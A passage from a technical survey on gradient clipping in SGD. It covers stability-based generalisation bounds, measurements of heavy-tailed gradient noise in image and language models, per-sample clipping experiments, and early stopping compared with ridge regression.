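A model with many features can fit all its training data even if its weights move only a short distance. In a linear model with a million features of size 1, the inputs have length 1,000, so moving the weights by 1 can change a prediction by 1,000. With ηc = 0.05, this takes 20 steps, compared with 20,000 if the inputs had length 1. Overparameterised models often have very many features, so the path-length bound constrains them little unless it accounts for feature size.

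The weights usually end up closer to the start than the bound allows, because steps in different directions partly cancel. If the directions were random and independent, 10,000 steps of full length would typically move the weights by 100 times ηc, a hundredth of the limit. Many steps may well have full length, since practitioners often use small thresholds, as Hübler, Fatkhullin and He point out in *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, although much of the theory requires large ones.

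### Replacing one training example

A training procedure is algorithmically stable if replacing one training example changes its output only a little. We can measure this by comparing the final weights from two runs that make the same random choices but use datasets differing in a single example. If the weights are always close, no single example has much effect on the fit, so the model should do about as well on new examples as on its training data.

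For a linear model with squared loss, the equivalence between per-sample clipping and a Huber loss leads to a simple stability bound. The two runs are identical until they draw the example that differs, and each such draw separates them by at most 2ηc. Steps on shared examples cannot push them further apart, because the Huber loss is convex, provided η is at most 2 divided by the largest squared input length. Each step draws the differing example with probability 1/n, so the expected distance after T steps is at most

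$$\frac{2\,\eta\,c\,T}{n}$$

With a million examples, a million steps, η = 0.01 and c = 5, the bound is 0.1, whether the replaced target was 1,000 or a billion. Unclipped SGD has no such limit. But the bound grows with the number of steps T, which is consistent with the earlier result that the weights of an exact fit shift in proportion to the target.

In a deep network, steps on shared examples can push the two runs further apart. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, therefore fall back on the path length. Both runs stay within ηcT of the same starting point, so they are never more than 2ηcT apart. They differ at all only if training draws the replaced example, which happens with probability at most T/n. The mean squared distance is therefore at most (2ηcT)² × T/n. If L limits the curvature, so that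 moving the weights by some distance changes any example's gradient by at most L times that distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two runs' gradients on any example is at most

$$\varepsilon \;=\; 2L\,\eta\,c\,T\,\sqrt{T/n}$$

The argument also works for normalised SGD, whose steps all have length η, but not for plain SGD, where a single extreme gradient can make a step arbitrarily long.

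### From stability to new data

Chen and colleagues bound the gradient of the expected loss F at the trained weights. This gradient is at most as long as the gradient of the training loss F_S plus the difference between the two gradients. If the p-th moment of the gradient noise is at most σ^p at all weights, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F-\nabla F_S\| \;\le\; 4\varepsilon + C_p\,\sigma\, n^{-(p-1)/p}$$

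where C_p is between 1 and 3. For weights fixed in advance, the difference would be an average of n independent noise terms, and the second term is the usual size of such an average. For a million examples and σ = 1, it is 0.001 at p = 2 and about 0.024 at p = 1.5.

Trained weights depend on the examples, so the proof first removes this dependence by evaluating each example's gradient at the weights that training would have produced with a fresh example in its place. These weights are independent of the original example, so its noise has mean zero. By stability, the swap adds an error of at most 2ε.

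Next, the proof truncates each noise term at a level u and applies the two clipping inequalities from the previous section. The truncated terms are still slightly correlated, because each set of weights depends on the other examples. Truncation never increases the distance between two vectors, so stability also limits this correlation, which adds another 2ε to the bound. Choosing u to minimise the bound gives the result.

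This truncation happens only in the proof, so the n^(−(p−1)/p) term applies to any stable procedure, with or without clipping. With p = 1.5, σ = 1 and a million examples, the best u is about 63,000, while the clipping threshold that Chen and colleagues recommend for training is around 6. Clipping during training helps by making ε small.

### The guarantee for a million examples

Adding the error left by training gives the full bound on the expected length of ∇F:

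$$\sqrt{\frac{2\Delta}{\eta T}} + \frac{G^p}{c^{\,p-1}} + \sqrt{L\eta\, G^p c^{\,2-p}} + 8L\eta cT\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}} + C_p\,\sigma\, n^{-(p-1)/p}$$

Here Δ is the starting training loss minus its minimum, and G^p bounds the p-th moment of the whole gradient. The first three terms come from stopping early, from clipping bias and from noise. The fourth is the stability term, which grows like T^(3/2) and so favours very short training. Chen and colleagues balance the terms with T of order n^(1/3), which gives a bound of order n^(−(p−1)/(3(3p−2))). For a million examples, leaving out constants, their schedule gives these values:

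| | p = 2 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps T | 100 | 100 |
| Learning rate η | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| Threshold c | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Distance limit ηcT | 32 | 40 |
| Exponent of 1/n in the bound | 1/12 | 1/15 |
| Bound on the gradient length | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many examples at p = 2, and 32,768 times as many at p = 1.5.

Each step uses a single example, so this schedule uses at most 100 of the million. The bound is also no better than 100 fresh examples would give. According to the convergence rates in the previous section, 100 steps of clipped SGD on fresh examples reduce the gradient to about 0.32 or 0.40. One pass through all million examples would reduce it to about 0.03 or 0.06, without a stability argument. Stability arguments help when training revisits examples, but this schedule stops long before that.

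The constants weaken the bound further. With L, G, Δ and σ all equal to 1 and p = 2, the schedule in the table gives a bound of 3.6, of which 2.5 comes from the stability term. But the gradient of the expected loss is already at most G = 1 before any training. Even the best choice of T, η and c only lowers the bound to about 1.8, and it takes over a billion examples to bring it below 1.

Chen and colleagues get better rates by averaging the clipped gradients with momentum and normalising each step. For a million examples, this allows about 1,000 steps at p = 2 and 2,200 at p = 1.5, which is still a tiny fraction of one pass. The bounds are 0.18 and 0.22 respectively, again without constants.

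A network that interpolates is far outside this range. With a million training examples, it takes about 14 million random steps to draw each one at least once. T/n is then about 14, and the stability bound is useless because T/n stands in for a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

A small gradient also does not imply a low test error. When both weights of the earlier network f = w₁w₂x are zero, the gradient is zero for every example, but the network predicts zero for every input.

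The curvature limit L is a strong assumption for networks with heavy-tailed targets. In the two-weight network with squared loss and x = 1, the curvature at zero weights is as large as the target, so a target of 1,000 requires L to be at least 1,000. If the targets have no upper limit, no finite L works. In a linear model the curvature depends only on the inputs, so extreme targets do not increase it.

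### Why more data can slow plain SGD

Larger datasets tend to contain larger extremes. With a tail index of α, the largest of n draws grows like n^(1/α). For α = 1.5, that is about 100 for a thousand draws and 10,000 for a million.

Shestakov, Takáč and Gorbunov (2026), in *From Optimization to Generalization under Heavy-Tailed Data*, show that plain SGD can be slower on larger heavy-tailed datasets. On a fixed dataset the gradient noise has finite variance, but the variance can grow with the size of the dataset. If the gradients have a tail index of 1.5, the largest of a million contributes about 10,000² / 1,000,000 = 100 to the mean square, while the largest of a thousand contributes about 10. Plain SGD then needs a smaller learning rate and more steps to reach the same accuracy on the larger dataset.

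Clipping at a fixed threshold prevents this growth. For the power-law variable X from the previous section, clipping at 100 gives an expected mean square of 37 for any n. Shestakov and colleagues prove that clipped SGD keeps favourable convergence guarantees as the dataset grows. They also derive generalisation bounds that depend heavily on the gradients near the optimum.

According to Chen and colleagues, these results assume a smooth, strongly convex objective and regularly varying gradient tails, meaning they follow a power law up to a slowly changing factor such as a logarithm. Overparameterised linear models do not meet the strong convexity condition, because their weights can move in some directions without changing the training loss. The gradients are also all zero at an exact fit, so extreme gradients can slow training only before the model reaches that fit.

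Yamada, Sato and Iiduka (2026) prove in *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise* that plain SGD with momentum converges, but at a slower rate than the best clipped or normalised methods.

### Convex losses and thresholds that rarely bind

Zeng and Lei (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods*, obtain a much stronger result for smooth convex losses. With per-sample clipping, the expected excess risk is of order 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million examples, ignoring constants. The number of steps is of order n^(p/(2p−2)). For a million examples, this is a million steps at p = 2 and a billion at p = 1.5, so the result covers a thousand passes through the data in the heavier-tailed case.

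Clipping does not improve their stability bound, which is the same as for plain SGD:

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{LT}{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{L}\,\eta\, T}{n}$$

The reason is probably the clipping threshold, which is of order G T^(1/p). By Markov's inequality, a gradient exceeds G T^(1/p) with probability at most 1/T, so on average clipping changes at most one step in the whole run of T steps.

Tong and colleagues also use a high threshold in their analysis of clipped SGD. They set it so that the noise at any one step exceeds an eighth of the threshold with probability below δ/(4T). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ/4, clipping has no effect at any step where the training gradient is less than half the threshold.

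It may seem odd that Zeng and Lei get a rate of 1/√n at p = 1.5, when the average of n draws with infinite variance has an error of order n^(−1/3). But smoothness rules out infinite variance in this setting. A non-negative loss f with curvature at most L satisfies

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 \le 2L\,f$$

so the mean squared gradient is at most 2L times the expected loss. If the expected loss is finite, so is the gradient variance. The result therefore leaves out squared loss with infinite-variance targets, where excess risk is undefined.

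The comparison with plain SGD also assumes that the average training loss stays below a constant during the run. One residual of r = 1,000 among 100 examples violates this in practice, because it raises the average of r²/2 to about 5,000. Zeng and Lei's bounds depend on the training loss, so examples that take long to fit loosen them.

Stability improves if the loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least λ in every direction. If the mean squared gradient also stays bounded, replacing one of the n training examples shifts the weights by an amount of order 1/(λn), plus a term that shrinks as training continues. This bound has the same form as Christmann and Steinwart's for penalised kernel regression, and it holds however long training lasts.

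*Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (Zeng, Lei and Ying, 2026) extends the approach to problems where the loss is minimised over one set of variables and maximised over another, as in adversarial training. With suitable thresholds, clipped training again has the same stability bound as unclipped training and an error of order 1/√n. The analysis covers losses that are convex in the first set of variables and concave in the second, and requires gradients with a finite second moment.

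### Bounds that count weights or information

In *High Probability Analysis for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Clipping*, Li and Liu (2023) bound the gap between training and expected gradients for all weights within a certain distance of the start. For a model with d weights, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared length of ∇F, averaged over the run, is at most of order

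$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The recommended number of steps is of order (n/d)^((3p−2)/(4p−4)). With 100 weights (d) and a million examples (n), this is 10,000 steps at p = 2 and 100,000 at p = 1.5. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is √(d/n), which is 0.01 in both cases. The image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had 1.65 million weights and 50,000 examples, so √(d/n) is 5.7 and the recommended number of steps is less than one.

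Li and Liu need clipping for the training part of their bound because it gives a high-probability guarantee even if the gradient variance is infinite. Clipping does not remove the dependence on d. As training continues, the training gradient shrinks but the region that the weights may have reached grows, so Li and Liu describe choosing the number of passes as implicit regularisation. Comparing gradients across this region requires a common upper limit on every possible example's gradient at the starting weights, which does not exist for squared loss with unbounded targets.

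*Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds how much information the trained weights contain about the training data. The proof adds Gaussian noise to the weights for the analysis only. More noise reduces this information but also changes the loss more, unless the loss is flat around the weights. For bounded losses, the best amount of noise gives a bound of order n^(−2/3) on the gap between training and expected loss, where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, this is 0.0001 for a million examples.

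Xiong and colleagues also study clipped SGD, under weaker conditions on the gradient's moments. Clipping helps because their bound depends on the variance of the gradients, which clipping at c limits to at most c². However, their main results require the loss to be bounded or to have tails as light as a Gaussian's. Clipping a gradient does not reduce the loss, so a residual of 1,000 still has a squared loss of a million.

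The role of clipping differs between these results:

| Result | Type of loss | Quantity bounded | What clipping contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Smooth, non-convex | Gradient of the expected loss | Limits the step length, which gives stability |
| Shestakov and colleagues | Smooth, strongly convex | Training and generalisation error | Stops larger datasets from slowing training |
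| Zeng and Lei | Smooth, convex | Excess risk | Same stability bound as plain SGD |
| Li and Liu | Smooth, non-convex | Squared gradient of the expected loss | High-probability training guarantee, same dependence on d |
| Xiong and colleagues | Non-convex, bounded or light-tailed | Gap between training and expected loss | Weaker conditions on the gradients |

The clipping thresholds also differ. For a million examples at p = 1.5, ignoring constants, Chen and colleagues' schedule clips gradients to a norm of about 6 and stops after 100 steps. Zeng and Lei's schedule runs for a billion steps and clips at about 1,000,000, so it leaves a gradient of norm 1,000 unchanged.

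## Heavy-tailed gradients in real networks and what clipping does to them

Theoretical analyses of clipping assume a tail index for the gradients. If the index is 2 in real networks, clipping offers much less benefit than if it is 1.2. Researchers have been measuring the index since 2019 and still disagree about its value, partly because the most common estimator can indicate heavy tails where there are none.

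### Two ways of measuring the noise

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with SGD without momentum or weight decay. Every 100 steps they split the training set into batches and subtracted the full gradient from each batch's gradient. They then estimated a single tail index from the pooled coordinates of all these differences.

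Their estimator assumes that the numbers are independent draws from an α-stable distribution. This family includes the Gaussian, at α = 2, and has power-law tails of index α below that. The sum of K such draws has the same distribution as K^(1/α) times one draw. A sum of 100 draws is therefore typically 10 times as large as a single draw when α = 2, 22 times when α = 1.5, and 100 times when α = 1. The estimator adds up the coordinates in blocks of K and compares the average log sizes:

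$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha}=\frac{1}{\log K}\Big(\text{average of }\log|\text{block sum}|\;-\;\text{average of }\log|\text{coordinate}|\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, the estimated tail index was between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for convolutional networks large enough to perform well. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the noise has infinite variance. Larger batches barely changed them, and a follow-up, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports the same. Averaging over a larger batch should make finite-variance noise look more Gaussian, so the lack of change seemed to confirm the heavy tails.

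Both findings have an explanation that doesn't require heavy-tailed noise. Suppose all the noise is Gaussian, but one coordinate in every 100 has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The sum of a block of 100 coordinates then has a typical size of about 100, while the average log size of a coordinate is close to that of the small ones. The estimator returns 1.01, and it does so at any batch size because larger batches shrink the noise in every coordinate by the same factor. Correlation has a similar effect, because the sum of 100 coordinates that move together is 100 times one of them.

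Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, objected to treating each coordinate of the noise vector as a separate number. They measured the length of the whole vector, which gives one value per batch. This is more useful for studying clipping, because clipping acts on the length of a gradient. By this measure, the noise in Şimşekli and colleagues' example was well concentrated.

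Before any training, the lengths of the gradient noise vectors for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs stayed close to their mean. For BERT, a language model that learns to fill in masked words, the lengths varied widely and some were far above the mean. As the sample grew, the estimated variance stabilised for ResNet-50, but for BERT it was still changing at nearly ten million samples.

They swapped the inputs to separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. BERT had heavy-tailed noise even on Gaussian inputs. Without its attention layers, which let each word draw on the others, it had heavy-tailed noise on Wikipedia text but not on Gaussian inputs. The noise also became more concentrated as BERT trained, so a clipping threshold that suits the start of a run may be wrong later.

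### Measurements from 2026

Recent work has moved to GPT-type language models but often still uses the coordinate estimator. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, applied this estimator to each weight matrix separately. Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, trained a small language model on 1.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and found noise consistent with an index of about 1.5.

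| Network | Part measured | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 (Şimşekli and colleagues) | All weights | 1.1–1.2 |
| Convolutional, 2 million weights, CIFAR images (Zhang and Lin) | Convolution matrices | 1.12–1.25 |
| Language model, 287 million weights (Zhang and Lin) | Attention matrices | Near 2 |
| Language model, 287 million weights (Zhang and Lin) | Last matrix of each feed-forward layer | 1.18–1.27 |
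| Language model, 70 million weights (Hübler, Pethick and Sra) | Gradient noise | About 1.5 |

The table is hard to reconcile with the measurements of vector lengths. Its coordinate estimates imply heavier-tailed noise in a small image classifier than in the attention matrices of a language model, whereas Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues found concentrated noise in their image model and heavy tails in BERT. Zhang and Lin present their index only as a descriptive estimate for pooled coordinates, and they used only 32 batches per checkpoint for the language model. If one batch in a thousand had an extreme gradient, a sample of 32 would include none about 97% of the time.

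The noise also tends to grow with the gradient, a finding that depends less on the estimator. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, trained a GPT-2-sized model on web text and found that the noise grew roughly in proportion to the gradient, both at the start and after 4,000 steps. The coordinates they plotted also had clearly heavier tails than a Gaussian. Zhang and Lin found that the noise generally increased with the gradient but was nearly constant in some groups of weights. Proportional noise is favourable for clipping because Lobanov and Koloskova's proof that the clipping bias can vanish relies on a condition of this kind.

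Gradient noise in language models is far from Gaussian, but the exact value of the tail index means little, and no finite set of measurements can prove that the variance is infinite.

### Rare words as another explanation

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed that heavy-tailed noise is one reason why SGD trains language models poorly compared with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap Between SGD and Adam* by increasing the batch size up to the full training set, which eliminates gradient noise. Adam kept its advantage. Sign descent with momentum, which uses only the sign of each coordinate, came close to Adam.

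A second paper from the same group, *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), traces the gap between Adam and gradient descent to rare words. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 32,768 words, those outside the 1,000 most common then make up about 32% of the text, although each occurs less than once in 10,000 words. Gradient descent learns these words slowly because each contributes little to the average gradient. Adam rescales the steps and learns rare and common words at more similar speeds.

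Yu and colleagues report experiments that support the same conclusion, although they interpret the results in terms of heavy-tailed noise. Normalised SGD did much worse than the newer optimisers Lion, which uses the signs of the coordinates, and Muon, which applies a similar operation to whole matrices. If extreme gradient lengths were the main obstacle, normalisation should have removed most of it. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry, since Lion rescales each coordinate separately and Muon rescales each matrix direction separately.

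Rare words can also produce gradients that look heavy-tailed. The input weights for a word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens have zero gradient in most small batches and a comparatively large one when the word appears. That large gradient is correct and informative, so clipping it shrinks a useful update.

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's scores is never longer than √2, so a huge gradient with respect to the weights requires a large Jacobian, which measures how strongly the scores respond to the weights. A huge gradient in these models therefore doesn't imply a wildly wrong target either. None of these measurements covers squared loss with wildly wrong targets.

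### How SGD makes heavy-tailed weights from ordinary data

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues showed that SGD can produce heavy-tailed weights from Gaussian data because it repeatedly multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by a random factor. Suppose each step halves that distance with probability 0.8 and doubles it with probability 0.2, while a little extra noise keeps the weight from settling. The chance that doublings ever outnumber halvings by k is (0.2/0.8)^k, or 4^(−k). The probability that the distance ever grows by a factor of x = 2^k is therefore x^(−2), a power law with tail index 2. If the probability of doubling rises to 0.25, the index falls to about 1.58 and the variance is infinite.

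Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*, derived explicit bounds for linear regression with a squared-weight penalty. They approximated SGD by a continuous random path whose noise is Gaussian at each instant but grows with the current loss. In the long run, the tail index of the weights is at most

$$1+\frac{2nB\,(s^2+n\lambda)}{\eta\, s^4}$$

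where n is the number of examples, B the batch size, η the learning rate, λ the strength of the penalty and s the largest singular value of the data matrix. For small enough learning rates, they also proved a lower bound that is often close to this one.

On 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch, the bounds are 2.48 and 2.91, so the weights have finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. Batches of four would raise the upper bound from 2.91 to about 8.7, while setting the penalty strength to 0.1 would raise it only to 2.93.

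Jiao and Keller-Ressel ran SGD 1,000 times from different starting points and compared the final weights with two families of distributions. Student's t-distribution fitted well, while the α-stable distribution greatly exaggerated the tails. They conclude that, contrary to some earlier work, heavy-tailed weights do not require noise with sudden jumps.

The analysis assumes that the model cannot fit the targets exactly. In an interpolating model, the gradient noise disappears at an exact fit, so SGD can settle there and the multiplication stops. Clipping also stops the multiplication, because each step can add at most ηc to the distance from the best weights, however large that distance is. With one weight and light-tailed data, a distant weight moves back towards its best value on most steps, so under clipping its distribution has exponential tails instead of power-law tails.

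### Whether heavy-tailed noise helps generalisation

Şimşekli and colleagues argued that heavy-tailed noise moves SGD towards wide minima, where the loss stays low over a large region of weights. Many researchers believe that wide minima generalise better. With Gaussian noise of scale ε, SGD has to climb out of a valley, which takes a time of order e^(2H/ε²) for a barrier of height H. With α-stable noise, it can jump over the barrier in one step, and the time is of order ε^(−α) regardless of H. For ε = 0.1, H = 0.1 and α = 1.5, these expressions are about 500 million and 30.

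The time SGD spends in each valley then depends on the valley's width. If two minima lie at distances of 1 and 3 from the ridge between them, the theory predicts that SGD spends 3^1.5, or 5.2, times as long in the wider valley. In the training runs, the estimated tail index fell during the first thousand or so steps. When it reached its lowest point, accuracy dropped suddenly and then recovered. This is consistent with a jump between valleys, but the researchers could not tell whether SGD had landed in a different one.

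In a related argument, the tail index measures capacity. *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the generalisation error by the dimension of the set of weights that training visits. A path driven by α-stable noise consists of tight clusters joined by long jumps, and covering it takes roughly r^(−α) balls of radius r. For r = 0.01, that is about 250 balls at α = 1.2 and 10,000 at α = 2. Heavier tails therefore make the set smaller and reduce the bound. But the result requires a bounded loss, so it does not cover squared loss with extreme targets.

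In *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Raj, Barsbey and colleagues (2022) analysed a model in which heavier tails reduce the generalisation error only up to a threshold that depends on the variance of the data. This result holds only if they measure error with a power below 2. Under squared error the procedure is not stable, because the heavy-tailed weights make the expected squared error infinite. For data with extreme errors, this seriously limits the claim that heavy tails help.

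The escape argument requires gradient noise at the minimum, but an interpolating model has none at an exact fit. The width of a minimum also depends on which weights represent the function. The earlier two-weight network f = w₁w₂x computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1), but at an exact fit to a single example with x = 1, the largest curvature of the squared loss is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. If a training target is wrong by 1,000, every exact fit reproduces that error, whether the minimum is wide or narrow.

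### Why clipping need not remove the benefit

If long jumps are what carries SGD out of narrow valleys, clipping might seem to trap it there. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021) proved that the opposite can happen, in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*. Let r be the distance from a minimum to the edge of its valley and b the longest step that clipping allows. Escape then takes at least l = ⌈r/b⌉ long steps close together, and the expected escape time is of order

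$$\eta^{-(1+(\alpha-1)\,l)}$$

In the example with valleys of width 1 and 3, if b = 2 and α = 1.5, clipped SGD can leave the narrow valley in one long step but needs two to leave the wide one, so the escape times are of order η^(−1.5) and η^(−2). Leaving out constants, clipped SGD stays in the wide valley 10 times as long as in the narrow one at a learning rate of 0.01, and 100 times as long at 0.0001. Without clipping, the ratio is 5.2 at every learning rate. As the learning rate goes to zero, clipped SGD spends almost none of its time in the narrow valley.

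The theorem keeps the longest step b fixed as the learning rate η falls, so the gradient threshold, b/η, has to rise. Engineers usually fix the threshold instead, which shortens the longest step along with the learning rate and may leave SGD unable to escape from any valley in a reasonable time. In experiments on image classifiers, Wang, Oh and Rhee injected heavy-tailed noise and found that average test accuracy was better with clipping than without it.

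### Clipping in language-model training

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues trained BERT using SGD with momentum, both with and without batch clipping, and tuned each version extensively. Clipping made training faster and lowered the final loss, but SGD still performed much worse than Adam.

They then replaced the single threshold with one for each weight. Their method, ACClip, keeps a running average of the size of each coordinate's gradient and caps that coordinate of the momentum at this average. The thresholds therefore follow the noise as it changes during training. These are the results on held-out text:

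| BERT model | Loss, Adam | Loss, ACClip | Accuracy on masked words, Adam | Accuracy on masked words, ACClip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 1.907 | 1.877 | 63.45% | 63.85% |
| 12 layers | 1.718 | 1.615 | 66.44% | 67.16% |
| 24 layers | 1.432 | 1.413 | 70.56% | 70.97% |

The improvements are modest, perhaps because Adam already limits extreme gradients. RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, divides each coordinate g of the gradient by √(βv + (1 − β)g²), where v is a running average of past squared gradients. The step therefore cannot exceed the learning rate divided by √(1 − β), however large g is. For β = 0.99, this limit is 10 times the learning rate. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues show that each RMSProp step is within a factor of two of a suitably clipped one.

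Clipping is still useful before such an optimiser. If one gradient is 1,000 times the usual size, it raises √v about a hundredfold, so the weight's next steps are about a hundred times too short. At β = 0.99, the effect takes around 900 steps to fade. Clipping the gradient first keeps most of it out of the running average.

Adaptive thresholds have since been used to stabilise training against loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the training loss that can ruin a long run. *ZClip* (2025) keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the batch gradient's norm, and clips only when the norm is unusually many standard deviations above the mean. Because it works on whole batches, it cannot identify which example caused a spike.

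### Per-sample clipping on real data

Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, compared batch and per-sample clipping. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 for 300 passes through the data, with momentum, weight decay and batches of 64. The tuned thresholds were 15 for batch clipping and 45 for per-sample clipping.

| | No clipping | Batch clipping | Per-sample clipping |
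|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 81.04% | 81.16% | 88.85% |
| Test accuracy | 57.96% | 58.84% | 64.64% |
| Training time (minutes) | 119 | 122 | 162 |
| Validation accuracy after 119 minutes | 58.90% | 58.94% | 64.40% |

Per-sample clipping raised test accuracy by almost seven points and kept most of that lead when all three methods had the same running time. It passed 60% validation accuracy after about 22 minutes, while the other two methods never reached 60%.

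But this doesn't look like regularisation in the usual sense, because clipping didn't narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. The gap was 23.1 points without clipping and 24.2 with per-sample clipping. The clipped network did better on new images because it fitted the training images better.

Batch clipping changed only about 0.13% of the gradients, so it was almost the same as no clipping. Per-sample clipping shortened about 11 of the 64 gradients in a typical batch. Nobile and Grohs suggest that per-sample clipping controls a small number of outliers, but 11 in 64 is about 17%, so it also seems to reduce the weight of many ordinary hard examples. Unlike in the label-noise experiments, nobody had corrupted the labels here.

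Their theory calls for a clipping threshold that rises from one example to the next within a batch. In practice, a constant threshold worked better, reaching 60.2% validation accuracy after 40 passes through the data, compared with 59.4% for the best rising threshold and 57.4% without clipping.

They also looked at rare bad runs, though only on a simple quadratic problem with power-law noise. Over 10,000 short runs, per-sample clipping beat batch clipping and normalised SGD both on average and in the worst runs. This measures how badly optimisation can go, not how large the error on a single new example can be.

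For a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the overhead of per-sample clipping outweighed its benefit. Nobile and Grohs tried a compromise with less overhead, based on gradient accumulation, in which a computer with limited memory processes a large batch in pieces and adds up the gradients. They clipped the gradient of each of the 64 pieces before adding it to the total, whereas the standard advice is to clip only the total. Each piece held eight sequences, so an extreme sequence could obscure the gradients of only the seven others in its piece.

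With a threshold of 1 and 5,000 training steps, clipping each piece lowered the validation loss at all three learning rates they tried:

| Learning rate | Clipping once | Clipping each piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 3.3495 | 3.3405 |
| 0.0008 | 3.3114 | 3.3059 |
| 0.001 | 3.2922 | 3.2830 |

The change added about 1.3% to the training time on a single processor. Raising the learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.001 lowered the loss by about six times as much as the change did. Validation loss is an average over tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether clipping each piece also reduced the largest errors.

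## Early stopping as a limit on model capacity

Clipping limits how far the weights can move in one step, and early stopping limits the number of steps. For a linear model with squared loss, simple formulas give how much the model has fitted by any step. Stopping early produces a result close to ridge regression, which adds to the loss an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights.

### How much training fits by time t

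When a linear model with squared loss is trained from zero weights with a very small learning rate, its weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow. Time t on this path is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If the rows of a matrix X hold the n training inputs, the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue s of each direction is the mean square of the inputs along it.

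In each direction, training moves the weight u towards û, the value that best fits the training data, at a speed proportional to s:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=s\,(\hat u-u),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(t)=\big(1-e^{-ts}\big)\,\hat u$$

Ridge regression with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² minimises s(u − û)²/2 + λu²/2 in the same direction, which gives u = û s/(s + λ). With λ = 1/t, the two methods fit these shares of û:

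| ts | Stopping at time t | Ridge with λ = 1/t | Ridge penalty that matches stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95/t |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58/t |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.0005/t |

The last column is s/(e^(ts) − 1), the penalty at which ridge regression fits the same share as early stopping. Early stopping is therefore equivalent to a ridge penalty that is close to zero in strong directions. It always fits more than ridge with λ = 1/t, but at most 1.30 times as much. The two methods differ far more in the share they leave unfitted, which at ts = 10 is 0.005% for early stopping and 9% for ridge.

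The capacity a model uses grows with training time. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. At t = 100, ten directions have ts (training time multiplied by eigenvalue) of at least 1, and at t = 10,000 a hundred do. A model with a million weights is still using only a small part of its capacity at that point. If training continues indefinitely, it fits every direction with a positive eigenvalue. At any given t, the share of each direction that has been fitted depends only on the inputs, so the stopped fit, like the exact fit, is a linear function of the targets, including any extreme ones.

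### The factor of 1.69

Suppose the true weight in a direction is β, the noise has variance σ², and a method fits a share h. The expected squared error of the weight is then

$$(1-h)^2\beta^2+h^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{ns}$$

The first term is the bias from signal the method has not fitted, and the second is the error from noise it has fitted. Stopping at t = 1/λ has less bias than ridge, and its noise term is at most 1.30² = 1.69 times as large, so its total error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proved this for every stopping time, without assumptions on the inputs.

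Errors on new inputs are harder to compare because new inputs do not vary in exactly the same directions as the training inputs. For these errors, Ali and colleagues proved the factor of 1.69 only on average, over true weights whose distribution has no preferred direction. Both comparisons need noise with finite variance, because the expected errors are otherwise infinite.

### Does ridge regression do better?

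Two recent papers appear to disagree about whether early stopping works better than an explicit penalty. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, conclude that gradient descent with early stopping "dominates" ridge regression. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, conclude that the best explicit penalty can be nearly optimal but the best stopping time cannot.

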